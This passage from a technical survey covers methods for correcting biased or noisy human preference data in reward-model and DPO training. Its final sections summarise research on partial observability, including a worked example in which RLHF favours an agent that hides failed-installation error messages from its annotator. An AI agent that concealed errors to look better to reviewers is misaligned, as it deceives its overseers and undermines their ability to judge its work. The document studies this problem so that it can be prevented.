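where θ is the score at which β falls to 0.5 and k controls how sharply it falls. In their main experiment, θ = 0.40 and k = 30. A choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch. The loss for each pair is −log σ(β[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]).

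D refers to the chosen answer, not the question. If someone with statistical training avoids the error in the Linda problem, that choice gets a high β even though the problem misleads most people. Horter and colleagues argue that such choices are especially informative and that a β based only on difficulty would discard them.

For their main experiment, the researchers used the test cases that Malberg and colleagues had built to look for biases in language models, leaving out stereotyping and keeping the other 29 biases. They reduced each case to two options, a correct one and one that shows the bias. They simulated biased feedback, without annotators, by recording the biased option as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these records and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. Mistral-7B then answered 2,900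 new cases, ten times each.

Without any of this training, Mistral-7B chose the correct option 42.4% of the time. These are the results after training on different mixtures of records:

| Biased records for each correct one | β = 1 for all | β from the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With the 3:1 mixture, fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 or assigning it at random did about as badly as β = 1. A quarter of the records in this mixture were correct, yet the trained model was correct less than 2% of the time. The 3:1 majority gives the biased option a reward lead of 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), and optimisation made the model choose that option almost every time.

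The improvement from 1.8% to 67.6% is very large, but the low starting point accounts for much of it. Random guessing between two options would be right about half the time, so 67.6% is a moderate result. With five biased records for each correct one, the method barely beats chance. Qwen3-8B, another open model, gained less over its untuned version, rising from 45.8% to 60.0%. The change in Mistral-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, was not statistically significant.

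Horter and colleagues repeated the experiment on 205 questions about eight biases, using a ChatGPT model to estimate D. The trained model was right 49.2% of the time, compared with 9% to 10% for fixed β. It also did 8.3 points better than the untuned model, but this difference was not significant with only 21 test questions.

The method's success depends heavily on whether the judging model can detect the bias. In the main experiment, the judge, an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time. For the 21 biases it detected with over 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points relative to training with β = 1. For the four it detected with under 55% accuracy, the gain was at most 1 point. The overall figure of 67.6% is therefore mostly an average of biases that training nearly eliminated and biases that it left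 in place.

For some biases, the judge consistently picked the wrong answer as the biased one, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse its verdicts. They also chose the values of θ and k that best separated correct from biased choices on a validation set. This is a modest amount of labelled data, but a developer who doesn't know the annotators' biases would have no such examples.

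### A model of choice or a way to weight data

The trained model mostly chose the correct answer, even though the simulated records favoured the biased answer on every question. A positive β cannot reverse a majority on its own, but the model could do so because β depends on which answer the annotator chose.

The formula does not describe how a person chooses between two answers, because the probabilities it gives for the two choices need not add up to 100%. For example, suppose a question has a correct answer A and a biased answer B, and the judge gives D = 0.3 to a choice of A and D = 0.5 to a choice of B, so that β is 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second. If A's reward is 1 higher, the formula gives a probability of σ(0.95) = 72% for choosing A and σ(−0.05) = 49% for choosing B, which add up to 121%.

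It makes more sense as a rule for weighting data. When the two rewards are equal, each record pushes them apart in proportion to its β. One correct record pushes toward A with a weight of 0.95, and three biased records push toward B with a combined weight of 0.15, so A's reward rises until it is about 2.6 above B's. If both choices had the same β, B would stay ahead. In general, the correct answer gets the higher reward when the ratio of its β to the biased answer's β is greater than the ratio of biased to correct records, which is three in the main experiment.

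So the information that puts A ahead comes from the judge, not from a better account of how annotators make mistakes. The method resembles deleting the records the judge rates as biased. Horter and colleagues did not compare it with deleting those records or with training directly on the judge's choices, so it's unclear how much the annotators' records contribute. The judge's score could instead be included in the model as a distortion term, which would keep the probabilities consistent.

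The same arithmetic limits what two further tests can show. In one, Horter and colleagues used the smaller set of questions and based β only on whether a question was likely to trigger a bias. The trained model was right 9.4% of the time, no better than with β = 1. They take this as a weakness of methods that consider only the situation. But every question in their data had the same 3:1 majority for the biased answer, so there were no easy comparisons for such a method to rely on. It could do better on real data, where difficulty varies.

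In the other test, they added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy dropped from 83% to 57%. They divided correct answers' average advantage in β when the judge was right by those answers' average disadvantage when it was wrong. This ratio stayed above 1, so they conclude that the method tolerates a poor judge. However, they didn't train new models on the noisy scores, and a ratio slightly above 1 would not overcome a three-to-one majority.

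The experiment also did not correct any human labels. Real annotators would not all make the same mistake at the same rate on every question, and most comparisons of AI answers have no answer key. In a dispute about tone or length, the judge would have to decide which preference is an error, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

### A β for each annotator

Another option is to give each annotator s a single β for all of their comparisons:

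P(A over B, for annotator s) = σ(βₛ[r(A) − r(B)]).

Since this β doesn't depend on the answer chosen, the probabilities add up to 100%. It also doesn't require a judge. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the scores and every annotator's β from the choices alone. Its algorithm estimates the scores while holding each β fixed, then estimates each β from how closely that annotator's choices follow the scores, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

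An annotator's β can also be negative. If an annotator compares 100 pairs of answers whose scores differ by 1 and picks the higher-scored answer only 27 times, their β is about −1, and each of their choices counts as evidence for the other answer.

Since choices alone can't determine the scale of β, Shejole and colleagues rescale the scores to a standard spread after each round. The direction is also ambiguous, because reversing the order of all the scores and the sign of every β leaves each predicted choice the same. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same formula to train systems on simulated control tasks, resolves this by assuming that reliable annotators outnumber those who consistently choose the worse option. When this held in the simulations, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time.

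Shejole and colleagues tested their method on two sets of human comparisons with known answers. In one, 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows how often the estimated scores put two items in the right order.

| Method | Faces (250,249 comparisons) | Passages (11,763 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
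| Crowd-BT (2013) | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Shejole and colleagues | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Crowd-BT is an older method that mixes faithful and reversed choices, so it belongs with the flip models. The gain over plain Bradley-Terry is 0.2 points for faces and 1.6 for passages. The gain on faces may be small partly because the organisers had already removed people who failed on pairs with a large age gap. The main practical advance is speed, since an earlier method based on the same formula reached 79.20% on the faces but took 83 seconds instead of 7.

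The gains were much larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial annotators who chose at random, always picked the same side of the screen, or deliberately gave the wrong answer. As the share of these annotators grew to 44%, plain Bradley-Terry became substantially less accurate, while the models with a β for each annotator lost the least accuracy. In simulations with very few comparisons, the extra parameters were a modest disadvantage. A per-annotator β is therefore most useful when annotators differ greatly in reliability and each has made enough comparisons to estimate it.

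*Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025) estimates item quality and rater reliability together in a Bayesian version of the model. *Who can we trust?* gives each language-model judge a similar reliability parameter when several judges compare texts. An annotator may be reliable on medicine but not on law, and Hosseini and colleagues cite work by Czempin and colleagues that lets β depend on both the annotator and the context.

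The methods that rely only on choices have trouble correcting a distortion that most annotators share. Suppose B's confidence sways nine out of ten annotators, so they choose A in 38% of comparisons, while the tenth checks the facts and chooses A in 73%. If most of the data look like this, the model will treat the majority as reliable and score B above A. It will also give the tenth annotator a negative β, so the only careful choices in the data will count as evidence for B.

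Researchers could protect against this by including some comparisons with known answers and estimating each β from those. Crowdsourcing platforms often already do this, but it is expensive, and many questions about AI responses have no known answer.

### Votes between related chatbots

β can also depend on how the two options relate to each other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. The site's scores predict how often any chatbot should beat any other. For example, the results of Llama 3 70B and its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B against shared opponents imply that the larger model should win 60.3% of their direct contests. It actually won 64.7% of the 7,797 votes that had a winner.

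If every pair had its own β, the model could fit any result, and no one could separate β from the scores using the votes. Bakshi and colleagues instead sorted pairs of chatbots by family relationship before looking at the votes, then estimated one multiplier on the score difference for each kind of pair. The multiplier for unrelated chatbots is set to 1.

| Relationship | Multiplier without ties (95% interval) | Multiplier with all ties included |
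|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.21 |
| Sizes in one generation | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.23 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.13 |

Votes between versions of one model are thus 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. This multiplier raises a predicted win rate from 55% to 57%, or from 70% to 76%. The estimate for versions is the least certain, because it rests on 17 pairs and depends on how the analysis treats ties. A smaller dataset from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.23, 1.21 and 1.16, with intervals that mostly include 1. The effect remained when Bakshi and colleagues restricted the larger dataset to English or to programming questions, or gave each chatbot a separate score for each week.

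One explanation is that the spread of voters' errors varies between pairs, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula requires it to be the same for every pair. If a voter overrates a trait that two chatbots share, the voter overrates both chatbots, and these errors cancel in the comparison. This makes the spread smaller and β larger. If errors for unrelated chatbots are uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 implies a correlation of about 0.47 between the errors for two versions of one model.

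Distortions could cancel in the same way, because two versions that write with equal confidence and at equal length benefit equally from those traits. Some evidence fits this. In the 2025 data, votes were more decisive when two chatbots worded their answers similarly, and less decisive when the answers differed greatly in length. But similar wording may only reflect shared ancestry, and Bakshi and colleagues can't rule out that the pattern comes from differences between voters.

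These results complicate the use of difficulty to set β. Voters declared more ties between versions of one model (44% of votes) than between unrelated chatbots (35%). But when they picked a winner between versions of one model, their choices followed the score difference more closely. A rule that lowered β for all similar pairs, on the grounds that they are harder to tell apart, would change it in the wrong direction for those votes.

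The effect matters little for the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated chatbots. Adding the multipliers moved no chatbot by more than three places. The effect matters more to a lab that wants to know whether a new version beats the old one, because ordinary scores put the log-odds between related chatbots about 9% too close to zero. The correction roughly halved this error on held-out votes, but the researchers could not establish that it helps predict the winner in votes involving newly released chatbots.

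Reward-model training often compares two answers from the same system, which tend to be very closely related. Bakshi and colleagues therefore tested whether such pairs also need a higher β, using 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. The multiplier for two summaries from one system was 1.17 (95% interval 1.08 to 1.24) in the full data, but only 1.02 (0.94 to 1.08) in the part meant for training reward models. Among pairs of machine-written summaries, more similar pairs had lower multipliers, the opposite of the pattern on Chatbot Arena. The researchers consider the test inconclusive, so developers don't yet have good grounds for raising β when both answers come from the same system.

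## Models that treat some reports as reversed

A low β describes annotators who mostly guess. A record can also be wrong because an annotator who prefers A clicks on B, misreads the instructions, or has the choice altered afterwards. The *flip probability* ε is the chance of such a reversal. If p is the probability that the annotator's own values lead to A, then

P(record shows A) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

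In the running example, where p is 73%, if ε is 0.3 then A wins in 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 59% of records. A β of 0.37 would also give 59%, but the two models make different predictions when one answer is much better.

| Value difference in A's favour | No error | β = 0.37 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 59% | 59% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| 5 | 99% | 87% | 70% |

People guess less as the gap between two options grows, but they are just as likely to misclick on an obvious pair as on a close one. Under the flip model, the share of reports favoring A is therefore at most 1 − ε, where ε is the probability that a report is reversed.

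### Undoing a known flip probability

A developer who knows ε can solve the formula for p:

p = (recorded share − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

Here (0.592 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.73, the original probability. Dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies sampling error, so at ε = 0.3 the same precision takes about eight times as many records as it would without flips. Randomised response removes the effect of its coin in a similar way, which also magnifies sampling error. A wrong ε biases the result. If no records were reversed but the developer assumes ε = 0.2, the correction turns 73% into 89% and doubles the estimated value difference from 1 to 2.

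When ε = 0.5, the recorded share is 50% whatever p is, and the formula divides by zero. When ε is above 0.5, the formula works again, but only for someone who already knows that most records are reversed. The same set of records, with A winning 41% of them, could come from annotators who prefer A 73% of the time with ε = 0.7, or 27% of the time with ε = 0.3.

When B's confidence cuts A's share to 38%, a correction with ε = 0.3 worsens the distortion by lowering the share to 19%. This happens because any ε below one half moves a share away from 50%. Recovering A's true share of 73% would require ε = 0.77, so the developer would have to know in advance that most records on such pairs are wrong.

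The formula also reverses choices at the same rate in both directions, which fits misclicks better than social desirability bias. In the earlier example, an audience reduced the blunt answer's share from 62% to 38%. If only annotators who privately prefer the blunt answer misreport, 39% of them must misreport to produce that drop. The symmetric formula needs ε = 1 to produce it, which means that all annotators report the opposite of their preference, including those who prefer the polite answer.

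### One flip probability for everyone, or one per annotator

The simplest choice is a constant flip probability ε. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of DPO that use one. Eric Mitchell's cDPO (2023) treats every recorded choice as correct with probability 1 − ε. This keeps the system from becoming too sure of any one record, but it doesn't undo the flips. With a recorded share of 59% and ε = 0.3, its best fit is 54%, which is further from the true share than the recorded figure is. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan's rDPO (2024) changes the loss so that the best fit is 73%, but someone still has to supply ε.

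ε can instead belong to the annotator. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which gives annotator k a reliability ηₖ = 1 − εₖ. Records from someone with η = 0.5 drop out of the fit, and records from someone with η near 0 count as evidence for the opposite choice. The algorithm starts by assuming that every annotator is perfectly reliable, then alternates between fitting the scores and re-estimating each η, much as Shejole and colleagues' method does with β. In effect, it measures reliability by agreement with the other annotators.

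Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated data with injected errors. They ranked 100 items using 4,000 comparisons from 100 simulated annotators of varying reliability. The table shows how often the estimated scores put two items in the right order.

| Average reliability | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, everyone assumed reliable at first | Crowd-BT, first estimates from five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
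| 0.91 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |

Crowd-BT does well even when annotators' average accuracy is 0.50, because annotators who are usually wrong are as informative as those who are usually right, once the algorithm has separated the two groups. At an average of 0.33, it labels the groups the wrong way round and does worse than the plain model. Testing each annotator on five pairs with known answers fixes this.

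Their other test used human choices with no injected errors. These were the reading-difficulty comparisons on which Shejole and colleagues later tested their own method. Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.8%. The annotators were known to be fairly good, and Crowd-BT estimated that about half of them were perfect, so there was little to correct.

### A flip probability for each pair

Xu and colleagues argue that the chance of an error should depend on what the annotator is reading. Their method, FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), assumes two stages. The annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, and then something external reverses the record with a probability that depends on the pair. A logistic regression predicts this probability from

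- the answers' average length and the difference in length,
- how probable the language model finds the two texts, since improbable text tends to be harder to read,
- the average of the two rewards and the gap between them.

The loss for each record is

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)],

where p is now the probability that the system being trained assigns to the recorded choice. Training alternates between the flip predictor and the system.

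Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to a recorded choice. Ordinary DPO pushes towards that choice with a strength of 0.27 (one minus the probability). FA-DPO adjusts this strength using ε, the probability that the recorded choice was reversed. The strength falls to 0.13 at ε = 0.3 and to zero at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.7 it is −0.19, so training pushes towards the answer the annotator rejected.

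Xu and colleagues injected the flips in most of their experiments. They built a random logistic model of flipping, adjusted it until the desired share of pairs scored above a threshold, and reversed those pairs. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, and checked how often it ranked unaltered test pairs correctly. These are the results on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated feedback:

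| Method | No flips injected | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 62.6% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 65.9% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| ROPO (another noise-resistant method) | 70.8% | 64.9% | 58.9% | 54.1% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

When 40% of records were reversed, FA-DPO also reached 78.9% with the larger Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 66.6% for the best alternative. On HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it reached 98.8% with Pythia-1B, compared with 62.0%.

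These large gains come from a test that favoured FA-DPO, because the injected flips followed a fixed rule and FA-DPO's predictor had the same mathematical form as that rule. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving the predictor only the length features, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.94 with the true flip probabilities, so most of the pattern could be predicted from length. FA-DPO did better with 40% of records reversed than with 10%, perhaps because the rule was easier to learn from more reversed examples. A constant ε is bound to do badly here because some kinds of pair are always reversed and others never are.

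The column without injected flips avoids this problem. There, FA-DPO still ranked more test pairs correctly than DPO, but its generated answers were no better. With an AI model as judge, FA-DPO's answers beat the original model's in 66.9% of comparisons, and DPO's did so in 67.0%. Because UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI system, even this column doesn't test whether FA-DPO corrects human mistakes. On unaltered HH_Golden, DPO ranked 98.9% of pairs correctly, which left almost no room for improvement.

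FA-DPO's features are also unsuited to distortions. They stay the same when the two answers swap places, so the flip probability ε can depend on how much the answers differ in length but not on whether the longer one is better. If annotators overrate long answers, they make mistakes when the shorter answer is better and are especially accurate when the longer one is. FA-DPO gives both kinds of pair the same ε if their features match.

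An appendix to the extended version of *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proves that the loss leads to the same best system as clean data would if ε is correct and not one half. A separate proof shows that the flip predictor converges to the right values if the system already predicts the true preferences. Each half of the method therefore depends on the other being right. In practice, early training has to bring the system to a good enough starting point, which assumes that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise errors.

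### Estimating which records are correct

RE-PO takes the Crowd-BT approach and applies it to training a language model. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, alternate between two steps. In the first, they estimate the probability w that each record is correct:

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)],

where p is the system's current probability for the recorded choice and η is the annotator's reliability. They then train the system with weight w on the recorded choice and 1 − w on the opposite one, and move η towards the average w of that annotator's records.

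For an annotator with η = 0.9, if the system gives the recorded choice a probability of 73%, w is 0.96 and the record counts almost in full. If the system gives it only 5%, w falls to 0.32. Training on that record then moves the system's probability from 5% towards 32%, whereas ordinary DPO would move it towards 100%. The record still raises the probability of the recorded choice, but much less strongly, so similar records with the opposite choice can outweigh it.

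Some of the records that RE-PO discounts look mislabeled. In one case, the instructions asked for only a category number. The answer labeled as preferred gave the number, then added a series of invented exercises, some with wrong solutions. The rejected answer gave the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a probability of about 4% that this label was correct.

Cao and colleagues' main experiment used two datasets of model-generated answers that don't identify annotators. They injected no flips and treated all records as coming from one annotator, so η was the same for every pair. They added RE-PO to four training methods on two models and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled win rate rose in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. The largest gain was for DPO on Mistral-7B, from 28.5% to 35.5%, but it shrank to between 2.4 and 2.9 points when η started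 at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9.

Another experiment, also without injected flips, gave each annotator their own η. It used MultiPref, a dataset with real disagreement among 227 human annotators.

| Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

This is the best evidence that a flip model helps with human data. But the win rates come from a language-model judge, so they measure how much the judge prefers the answers and not how well the answers fit the annotators' underlying values. Most annotators had estimated reliabilities close to 1, but some had much lower ones. MultiPref has no answer key, so it is unclear whether those annotators were careless or just disagreed with the rest.

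Cao and colleagues tested the reliability estimates by adding controlled noise to copies of UltraFeedback, using GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimates closely followed the true reliabilities. The researchers also proved that the estimates converge to the right values if the system's probabilities match the true preferences. They acknowledged that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to treat wrong labels as correct.

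### When most annotators make the same mistake

All of these methods need a reference to compare each record with. Crowd-BT uses scores fitted to everyone's choices, and FA-DPO and RE-PO use the predictions of a system trained on those choices. If most annotators share a distortion, these scores and predictions will be distorted too.

In the earlier example, the nine annotators swayed by B's confidence choose A in 38% of comparisons, and the tenth, who checks the facts, in 73%. With flip probabilities for each annotator, two explanations fit these choices equally well:

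| | Majority is mostly right | Careful annotator is right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that A is truly preferred | 27% | 73% |
| Reliability of the nine | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Reliability of the one who checks | 0 | 1 |

Crowd-BT starts with the assumption that every annotator is reliable, so its first fit follows the pooled share of 41% and leads to the first explanation. The careful annotator's choices then count in favour of B, as they do with a negative β. Discarding inconsistent annotators would at least not reverse their evidence.

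A distortion that affects only some pairs is harder to notice. Suppose five annotators have each shown a reliability of 0.9 on ordinary questions, and four of them choose B on an obscure one. If their errors are independent, the odds that B is better are 9⁴ / 9, or 729 to 1. But if B's confident tone misled all four, their votes may carry little more information than one. The method turns this shared mistake into near certainty because it treats their errors as independent.

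Some methods give agreement extra weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's reliability and the most likely true preference, then gives pairs more weight in training when reliable annotators agree on them. A 5–0 vote therefore has more influence than a 3–2 vote. This is sensible when disagreement comes from carelessness, but if a response's confident tone sways all five annotators toward the worse response, the pair gets the highest possible weight. If only three are swayed, the pair gets a lower weight even though the two dissenters are right.

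Dissenters may also have different values. Cao and colleagues say that legitimate disagreement is equivalent to noise for an algorithm that learns a single collective preference. In the earlier example where 24% of annotators valued accuracy and the rest wanted a direct reply, a flip model would tend to treat the 24% as unreliable, even though everyone reported faithfully.

In Chen and colleagues' simulation, a few known answers corrected the direction, but the errors were independent of the items' features. To correct a distortion, the known pairs must include some in which the misleading cue favors the worse answer, such as a confident false answer paired with a hedged true one. If the confident answer is always right in the known pairs, annotators who rely on confidence will score well, and the model will then give their mistakes more weight.

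## Models of what the annotator saw and believed

A bias term, a lower β and a flip probability all adjust for wrong choices without explaining them. Another approach starts with what the annotator could see. If annotators judge an answer by what they believe about it, the distortion comes from the gap between the value they think it has and its underlying value. A developer who knows those beliefs can calculate the distortion instead of fitting it as a free term.

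Let ū(A) be the value of answer A averaged over everything the annotator thinks might be true of it. The annotator then chooses by

log-odds(A over B) = β[ū(A) − ū(B)],

so each answer's distortion is d = β(ū − u). The noisy-impression model, in which annotators guessed at accuracy partly from tone, was one case of this.

### An error that annotators notice 30% of the time

In the running example, A is 1 unit better than B, which is confident but contains an error. Suppose the error makes B 1.5 units worse, so that B without the error would be 0.5 units better than A. With β = 1, annotators who notice the error choose A in σ(1) = 73.1% of comparisons. Annotators who miss it judge B as if it were sound and choose A in σ(−0.5) = 37.8%. The running example reached the same 38% by adding an unexplained 1.5 to B's log-odds, which here is the penalty that annotators leave out when they miss the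 error.

If annotators notice the error 30% of the time, A's share is

0.3 × 0.731 + 0.7 × 0.378 = 0.484.

The worse answer narrowly wins, and an ordinary reward model scores it 0.07 above A.

To correct this, the developer needs the 30% and one more number, which is how often annotators choose A over a sound version of B. Comparisons with confident answers that an expert has checked would supply it. If annotators choose the hedged answer in 37.8% of those, then the share among annotators who noticed B's error is

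(0.484 − 0.7 × 0.378) / 0.3 = 0.73,

which gives back the true difference of 1. The division by 0.3 magnifies sampling error, so the same precision takes about 14 times as many comparisons as it would if everyone noticed the error. A wrong detection rate also biases the result:

| Assumed detection rate | Inferred share for A with the error known | Inferred value difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary training) | 48% | −0.07 |
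| 50% | 59% | 0.36 |
| 30% (correct) | 73% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 91% | 2.29 |

A comes out ahead at any assumed rate between about 17% and 87%, so even a rough estimate gives the right order. Below 17%, the formula gives a share above 100%, so the developer can at least see that the assumed rate is wrong.

### When the annotator sees only part of the work

Annotators can also lack information because nobody shows it to them. A chatbot may read web pages that the user never sees, and a software agent may run thousands of commands and return a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF learns under this *partial observability*. In its model, the annotator sees two observations, such as logs, and assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced each one. The annotator uses these probabilities to work out the expected value of each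 observation, then chooses between the two with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the annotator saw everything, so it learns how good the annotator believes the system's behaviour is and trains the system to maximise that. Lang and colleagues prove that this can go wrong in two ways. In *deceptive inflation*, the system looks better to the annotator than the truly best system does, and the annotator overestimates it more. In *overjustification*, the annotator underestimates the system less than they would the best system, but the system achieves less real value. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

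The proof uses the fact that a system's believed value minus its true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If training picks a system that looks better than the best one but is worse, this difference must be larger for the chosen system, so it has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. Lang and colleagues argue that the problem extends to DPO.

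In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers alone are worth 1 and both together are worth 11. A failed CUDA installation brings the total to −4, or to −5 if the agent hides the error message. The annotator reads only the log, which looks the same after a hidden failure as it does when the agent stops after the drivers. Suppose the annotator considers these two explanations equally likely. The log then looks worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's options compare as follows:

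| Strategy | True value | Value as the annotator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the agent that hides errors, because annotators prefer a log that shows no errors to one that shows a failure. It would stop favoring this agent only if annotators put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6.

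But an annotator's suspicion can also lead RLHF to select a worse agent. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a value of 1. An annotator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values that log at −4.4. Because stopping looks like a cover-up to this annotator, RLHF selects the agent that tries CUDA and shows any error, which is worth −2.5.

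Both failures depend on the annotator's beliefs staying fixed while the system changes. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the system behaves would estimate its value correctly on average, whatever the log left out. They consider this unrealistic, because an annotator would have to know how often the system hides errors before judging its logs.

### Recovering the true values

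When an annotator sees only part of what happened, even unlimited comparisons determine only the average value of each observation over the possibilities the annotator believes are consistent with it. A developer who knows the annotator's beliefs can work backwards from these averages, but sometimes several sets of true values produce the same averages.

A second example from Lang and colleagues has only one solution. An agent has installed Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Compared with stopping there, a successful installation is worth 5 and a failed one −1. By default, the log shows only errors, so a success looks the same as no attempt. The agent can switch on a long log that also shows success, but the annotator dislikes reading it, which lowers the value by 1. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and the annotator thinks there is a 10% chance that a log without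 errors means success. To the annotator, a log without errors then looks worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The default attempt is worth 2 on average but appears to be worth −0.25, while the attempt with the long log is worth 1.5 and appears to be worth the same. Ordinary RLHF therefore chooses the long log.

A developer who knows that the annotator gives a silent success a 10% chance can undo this. The developer can learn the value of stopping after Python, set to 0 here, from comparisons of other logs that each have only one explanation. The annotator values the silent log at 0.5, which must be 10% of the value of a silent success, so a silent success is worth 5. Training on the corrected values selects the default attempt.

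The CUDA example can't be solved this way. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so the developer can learn only an average of the two cases' values from the annotator's choices. If the annotator considers the cases equally likely, the choices fit a value of 11 for both, but they fit just as well a value of 1 with error messages left on and 21 with them switched off. Training on the second pair of values would teach the agent to hide errors, even though the developer's model of the annotator is exactly right.

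Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a synthetic annotator in four settings where ordinary RLHF had picked the wrong strategy. Training that used the annotator's true beliefs found the best strategy in all but one, the CUDA example with even odds of success. They attribute its success in the CUDA example with 10% odds to luck, because the same ambiguity was present there.

They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. The guarantee weakens as the beliefs get closer to ones that would leave ambiguity. In the NumPy example, a developer who assumes 12% instead of 10% infers a value of 4.2 instead of 5, and one who assumes 20% infers 2.5. If ambiguity remains, the developer needs different data, for example from annotators who see the complete record of some runs.

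### Beliefs about features

No annotator has a probability in mind for every sequence of commands that could lie behind a log. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole. Their *human belief model* has four parts:

- the features that matter to the annotator,
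- how strongly each piece of the system's behaviour really has each feature,
- how strongly the annotator believes each observation has it,
- any limits on the weights the annotator might give the features.

The true value is a weighted sum of the real strengths, and the annotator's score is a sum of the believed strengths with the same weights. The developer knows the scores and the belief model, and uses them to solve for the weights.

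In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a reviewer scores four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. The reviewer believes that none of the code has a hole, so their attitude to holes never affects a score. The scores would be the same whether the reviewer liked security holes or hated them. Adding one piece of code in which the reviewer notices a hole makes it possible to tell which, even though the earlier mistake remains in the data.

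Suppose valid code is worth 3 points and a security hole takes away 5. Two similar valid programs each have a hole. The reviewer misses the first hole and gives that program a 3, but notices the second and gives that program a −2. An ordinary reward model is fitted to the actual code, so it averages the two scores to 0.5 and estimates that a hole takes away only 2.5 points. The belief model treats the 3 as a score for safe code, which is what the reviewer thought it was, and recovers the full 5.

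Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when it leaves no ambiguity about true values. A model is complete if the real feature strengths of any possible behaviour are a weighted sum of strengths the annotator has attributed to observations. Annotators may therefore misjudge many cases, but they must at least sometimes notice each kind of flaw that matters. In the A/B example, correction is possible with a detection rate as low as 30%, but not with a rate of zero.

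Prior knowledge can replace some of the data. In another example, a child scores stories with four features, including scariness and moral lessons. If the developer knows that children who like one of these two features dislike the other just as much, the child's scores for three suitable stories are enough to determine all four weights.

These results assume that the developer knows the annotator's numerical scores, not just the score differences that comparisons reveal. Lang and Forré extend the theory to comparisons when the feature strengths always add up to the same total, a condition that language models' internal representations typically don't meet.

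### Doing without an exact belief model

Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, so nobody can build an exact belief model. Lang and Forré show that a substitute is good enough if it *covers* the true model, meaning that whatever weights the annotator has, some weights in the substitute produce the same true values and the same scores. If the substitute is also complete, any weights that reproduce the annotator's scores give the right values. A substitute with more features is more likely to cover the true model, but it can leave more ambiguity, so it may need more varied observations.

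They propose building the substitute from a large AI model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes as it reads a text. Earlier research found that weighted sums of these numbers can represent many human concepts. The developer would need two versions of the representation, one for what the system really did and one for what the annotator understood. The developer would fit weights to the second version to reproduce the annotator's feedback, then apply the same weights to the first version to score the system's real behaviour.

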